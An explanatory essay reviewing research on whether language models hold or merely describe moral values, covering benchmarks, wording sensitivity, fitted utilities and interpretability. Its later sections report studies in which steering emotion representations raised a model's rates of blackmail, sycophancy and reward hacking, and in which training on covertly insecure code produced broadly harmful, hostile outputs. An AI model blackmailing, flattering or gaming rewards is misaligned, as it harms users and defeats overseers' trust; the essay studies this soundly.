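In some studies, people preferred ethical advice from AI to advice from other people. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argue in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026) that good advice does not show that a model understands moral problems. They distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

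The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it. In people, the knowledge usually explains the use. Haas and colleagues see a **facsimile problem** with language models, meaning that it is hard to tell whether a model has reasoned about a moral question or reproduced patterns from its training data. That data includes the best-known moral dilemmas and expert writing about them, so good answers to those dilemmas are weak evidence of reasoning.

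They therefore want new cases designed to mislead a system that relies on resemblance. In one of their examples, a man has a child through artificial insemination with his own father's sperm, which makes him both the child's father and half-brother. No relatives had sex, so a model that condemned this as incest would probably be responding to the unusual family ties. A relevant response would consider how the child might feel about those ties.

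Testers should also vary the details of a moral question. A lie to one's spouse is usually more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Monday, so a competent model should change its judgment only for the surprise party. The format of the question should not matter either, yet researchers have found that some models gave opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

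Pluralism also makes a model's values harder to test. Moral views differ between cultures, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that a single model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. A test might then measure how well the model adopts one of these standpoints rather than what it would otherwise do.

Moral competence in this sense is mainly the ability to apply values. A swindler may understand exactly why his plan would hurt an elderly victim and still not care. So even a model that passed every such test might not hold the values it applied.

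Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, draw a formal line between describing and applying. To describe the values of a population π, a model has to predict the probability of each judgement j that its members would make about a question q:

P(j | q, π).

To apply a moral theory, a model has to produce a judgement and a valid derivation of it from the theory's principles and the relevant facts. A model could correctly predict that 70% of a country's adults think a doctor should not lie to a frightened patient, yet be unable to derive that judgement from any principle. Another model could derive it from a rule against lying even if most people in the country disagreed.

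Many tests use questionnaires that measure how much someone cares about harm, fairness or loyalty. Kierans and colleagues object that such a score does not show how that concern shapes a person's judgments. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant both care about harm, but the utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while the Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent. The group's laboratory, RIET Lab, ran a small test of how well 12 leading models apply principles. The scores were low, but follow-up experiments suggested that the output format and the task's framing caused much of the problem.

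### Finding the facts that matter

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models could find the morally relevant facts for themselves. They divided moral competence into five skills:

- identifying the relevant features of a situation
- judging how important each one is
- giving reasons why it matters
- combining the reasons into a verdict
- recognising what further information would help.

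In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 scenarios from published studies. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each skill. The researchers gave each model a score β, with the human answers fixed at 0, so that the probability of a model's answer beating a human one was

1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

No model did worse than people on any skill, and four did better at identifying the relevant features.

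Published scenarios make the model's task easier by leaving out irrelevant details and using words such as "steal" that show what is at stake. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection, removed the morally loaded language and mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers. The table shows the scores for identifying relevant features, converted into the probability of beating the human answer.

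| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. The direction clearly changed, but even the worst model's answer would still have won about two in five comparisons. Models did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions, which suggests that their main weakness was in identifying what mattered.

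The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because the researchers used each model's first answer but chose the best of several human answers for every scenario. The new scenarios also differed from the old ones in several ways, so the fall could come from the irrelevant details, the plainer language or the fact that no model had seen them before. The philosophers' answers did no better than those of other people, either because training in philosophy doesn't help with such cases or because the judges, who were not philosophers, could not see the difference. The judges assessed only what the models wrote, so they could not tell whether a fact that a model called important had influenced its verdict.

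One of Kilov's co-authors later defended the models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Leading models' analyses had covered only about 60% to 75% of those points. Zhu and Lazar suspected that the task partly explained the low scores, because nobody puts every relevant consideration into one essay. They asked models to write lists, as the philosophers had, and used another model to check how many of the philosophers' points the lists included.

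| Model | Score for its list | Score for its essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' points broke MoReBench's rule against tying a point to one line of argument. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote these points more generally, the average score for the essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

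These results make it hard to attribute the low scores to ignorance of moral considerations, but they are weaker evidence that the models can reason with those considerations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, listed slightly more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro but wrote much weaker essays, so the lists may mainly measure knowledge of what people usually say about such cases. General points are also easier to match than specific ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good lists and still fail in messier situations, and that their results do not show whether it makes its judgements for the right reasons.

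The two studies are compatible because a model can know which kinds of fact matter morally and still overlook one in a long, untidy story. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar find in *Beyond Verdicts* that tests in general put too much weight on verdicts and too little on reasoning.

### The same dilemma in different words

A system that holds a value should act on it however the situation is worded. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested this without deciding which choices were right. They gave nine leading models control of simulated agents in three dilemmas. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests it needs to intervene at once.

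The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma with the same facts in different words, and raised the stakes in five steps, from a contained leak to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They set four conditions for a coherent policy:

- **Verdict stability:** rewording does not change the choice.
- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, the agent may change its choice at some point, but it does not switch back and forth.
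- **Decisiveness:** repeated runs of the same situation do not come out like coin tosses.
- **Pareto viability:** the agent does not choose an option that is worse for everyone when a better one is permitted.

Models' answers are partly random, so small differences between wordings mean little. If an agent intervenes half the time, its rate over 100 runs will typically vary by about 5 percentage points by chance. Libert and colleagues found differences of up to 99 points between wordings at the same level of danger. No model met the conditions in all three dilemmas, and success in one did not predict success in another.

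The figure of 99 points is the most extreme case, and the researchers measured stability on dilemmas they designed to have two defensible answers. Wording can also sway people facing a close choice. But when a model almost always intervenes after one wording and almost never after another, the wording determines what it does, and the model is not treating the choice as close.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* concludes that people cannot currently align such agents with human values in any meaningful way. That is too strong for evidence from three dilemmas, but the results count against the claim that these models hold stable values about how to handle those dilemmas. Passing the tests would not have proved that they hold such values, because an agent that never intervened would be stable, monotonic and decisive without taking in any of the facts. Only the last condition would reveal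 this, because the agent would still do nothing after the manager gave permission to stop the leak.

### Fitting a utility to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in a broader range of choices. They presented language models with many pairs of possible outcomes and asked which outcome in each pair the model preferred. They then tried to assign every outcome a utility, a number representing how strongly the model favours it.

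Because a model may answer differently when asked again, the method treats each utility as a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the probability is Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76.

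The method can fail to fit a model's preferences, so a good fit is informative. Suppose a third outcome, w, has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. The model should then prefer y to w about 76% of the time and x to w about 92% of the time. If it usually preferred w to x, its preferences would form a cycle. No utilities could represent them, because x would need a higher mean than y, y a higher mean than w, and w a higher mean than x.

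Larger models' choices generally fit a utility function better and contained fewer cycles. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the fitted values were unwelcome. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others, a preference the model may deny when asked directly.

Coherence alone is weak evidence that a model holds values. A program that looked up survey ratings and always chose the higher-rated outcome would be perfectly coherent. A model that became better at predicting what people prefer would also give more consistent answers. The unequal values that models place on lives in different countries are harder to explain as a report of what people say they value, though a model could have absorbed them from how people write about those countries.

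### Rankings that appear only on average

The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, which cancels a simple bias toward the first option. Suppose a model would choose x over y 60% of the time without this bias, and the bias adds 20 points to whichever option comes first. The model then chooses x 80% of the time when x comes first and 40% when x comes second, which averages to 60%.

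Averaging can also produce a ranking that the model never followed. In this invented example, a model compares three wrong acts.

| Probability that the model judges | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x worse than y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| y worse than z | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| x worse than z | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

In the first order, the model usually judges x worse than y, y worse than z, and z worse than x. In the reversed order, it usually makes the opposite judgment about each pair. But the averages rank x as the worst act, then y, then z.

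Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found something similar in real models. They asked five models to judge which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated a different principle, such as fairness or loyalty. They used six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices followed a single ranking of the principles at least half the time for every pair. Only 8 sets met a stricter threshold of nine times out of ten. Even 8 of 60 is far better than chance, because seven principles form 21 pairs, and random choices on 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case,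 Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other.

When the researchers averaged all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have stable rankings, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people have. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact of aggregation.

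The averaged rankings probably reflect something the four models share, since averaging unrelated errors would be unlikely to produce nearly the same ranking in each. They could reflect weak preferences that the order of the options often overrides, or what all four models learned about people's moral views. Either way, the averaged ranking is a poor guide to what a model will choose in a particular case, and a value has only a weak influence on choice if swapping two options can override it. The test also recorded models' choices before any extended reasoning, and a model that reasons first may choose differently.

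Another reason for caution is that a model's general statements about values can conflict with its judgements of particular cases. Kierans and colleagues cite work by Nunes and colleagues in which models answered a questionnaire about moral values consistently, but their answers conflicted with how they judged concrete violations. People can be hypocritical too, but if a model's stated values don't predict its judgements, its statements at best describe values without showing that the model holds them.

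### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites a finding by Schramowski and colleagues that models' internal spaces contain a "moral direction". A phrase's position along this direction matches people's ratings of how acceptable they find the act it describes. A model could match these ratings just by representing human opinion accurately, so the match doesn't show that the direction influences what the model does.

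Experiments on emotion go further, because they include interventions. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. Zare's *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the study had not yet been peer reviewed and describes its main results. The model's representations work across many contexts, and related emotions have similar representations. The main differences among the representations correspond roughly to how pleasant and how arousing the emotions are. The model also represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other participant's.

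When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened these representations of emotions, the model's preferences changed, as did its rates of blackmail, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (satisfying a scoring rule without doing the intended task). They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour modelled on that of a person with an emotion and produced through abstract representations of that emotion. They do not infer that the model feels anything.

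The interventions show that the model uses these concepts for more than talking about emotions. But its representations for the present speaker overlap with ones that researchers found using stories about other people. A novelist who imagines a character's despair will write different actions for him, and the model may be doing something comparable when it produces its own actions. Unlike the novelist's text, an agent's text can send an email or run a program, so a portrayal can have real effects.

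The valuation part of the checklist also depends on when these states occur. Zare points out that an emotion can't be accurate in the way a belief can, but it can be appropriate to its situation. Suppose a representation of alarm became active because a patient was getting worse, however her condition was described, and led the model to look for a better treatment. That would be an important part of valuing her recovery. If alarming language about a healthy patient had the same effect, the representation would be tracking the tone of the text. Zare adds that researchers have not systematically tested whether emotion representations stay the same when a text is reworded without changing its meaning.

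### Narrow training with broad effects

One experiment suggests that models connect very different kinds of bad conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write code with security holes without warning the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave harmful advice or expressed hostility to people when asked about things unrelated to programming. Training on similar code did not have this effect when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on different material, including bad medical advice.

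Researchers at OpenAI examined the internal activity of such models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found features that became more active after the harmful training, including one associated with morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening that feature in a normal model produced bad behaviour, and weakening it in a harmfully trained model reduced that behaviour.

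An obvious explanation is that the model has a general representation of good and bad. Insecure code and dangerous medical advice have little in common in subject or style, but both harm the person who asked for help. Training on one could therefore affect the other through a representation of harm or wrongdoing. The control experiment supports this explanation, because the code stayed much the same and only the reason for it changed. The explanation also fits poorly with the expectation, drawn from McDowell, that an outsider would not see what very different wrongs have in common.

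But a representation of *character* would explain the results just as well. Suppose a model treats its training examples as evidence about who is writing. To take invented figures, it starts with a 1% probability that the author is malicious. A malicious programmer hides a security hole in half of her programs, and an ordinary one leaves an unmentioned hole in 1% of his. After one such program, the odds that the author is malicious are

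(0.01 × 0.50) : (0.99 × 0.01),

which is a probability of about 34%. After two, it is about 96%. Someone malicious would probably give bad medical advice as well, so the model's other answers change. If a teacher has asked for insecure code, both programmers would supply it, and the probability stays at 1%.

Someone who understands human behaviour well would make this kind of inference, and it requires no preference for good or bad. The feature for morally dubious characters is some evidence for this explanation. The two explanations overlap, because a model needs some grasp of what makes conduct malicious to predict what else a malicious person would do. So the experiments are fairly good evidence that models have a broad representation connecting different kinds of wrongdoing. They are much weaker evidence that models treat wrongdoing as something to avoid, because the same representation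 can apparently steer a model towards harm after modest training.

### What a good describer would also do

If a model only predicted how people write about right and wrong, it could still list the considerations that philosophers list, and on average it would rate physical harm as worse than disloyalty. Its preferences would become more coherent as its predictions improved. Its verdicts might change with the wording of a question, because different wordings suggest writers with different views. Most results from moral tests and fitted utilities are therefore compatible with a system that only describes human values.

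A better test of whether a model applies values is to give it new cases in which it must pick out the relevant facts, and to check that its verdict changes when those facts change and only then. A model could not pass this test just by describing past opinions. It could pass by predicting how a thoughtful person would judge each case, but that would require much the same reasoning as the person's, so the model would be doing more than describing opinions.

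The intervention results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that language models only describe values. When researchers strengthened an emotion concept in a model, it blackmailed people more often. That would not happen if the model could report that blackmail is wrong but its choices never depended on any evaluation, so something evaluative does influence what these models do. However, a system that only describes values would respond in the same way if its predictions controlled its actions, because it would act out whichever character the text or its training suggested.

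A change of role might distinguish a model that holds a value from one that only continues the patterns in its input. A doctor who cares about patients can write a convincing story about a negligent doctor and still treat a real patient with great care. A model that held the same value could also write the story well. If it then had to manage a patient's treatment with the story still in its input, it should base its choices on the patient's condition, not on the character it had just portrayed.
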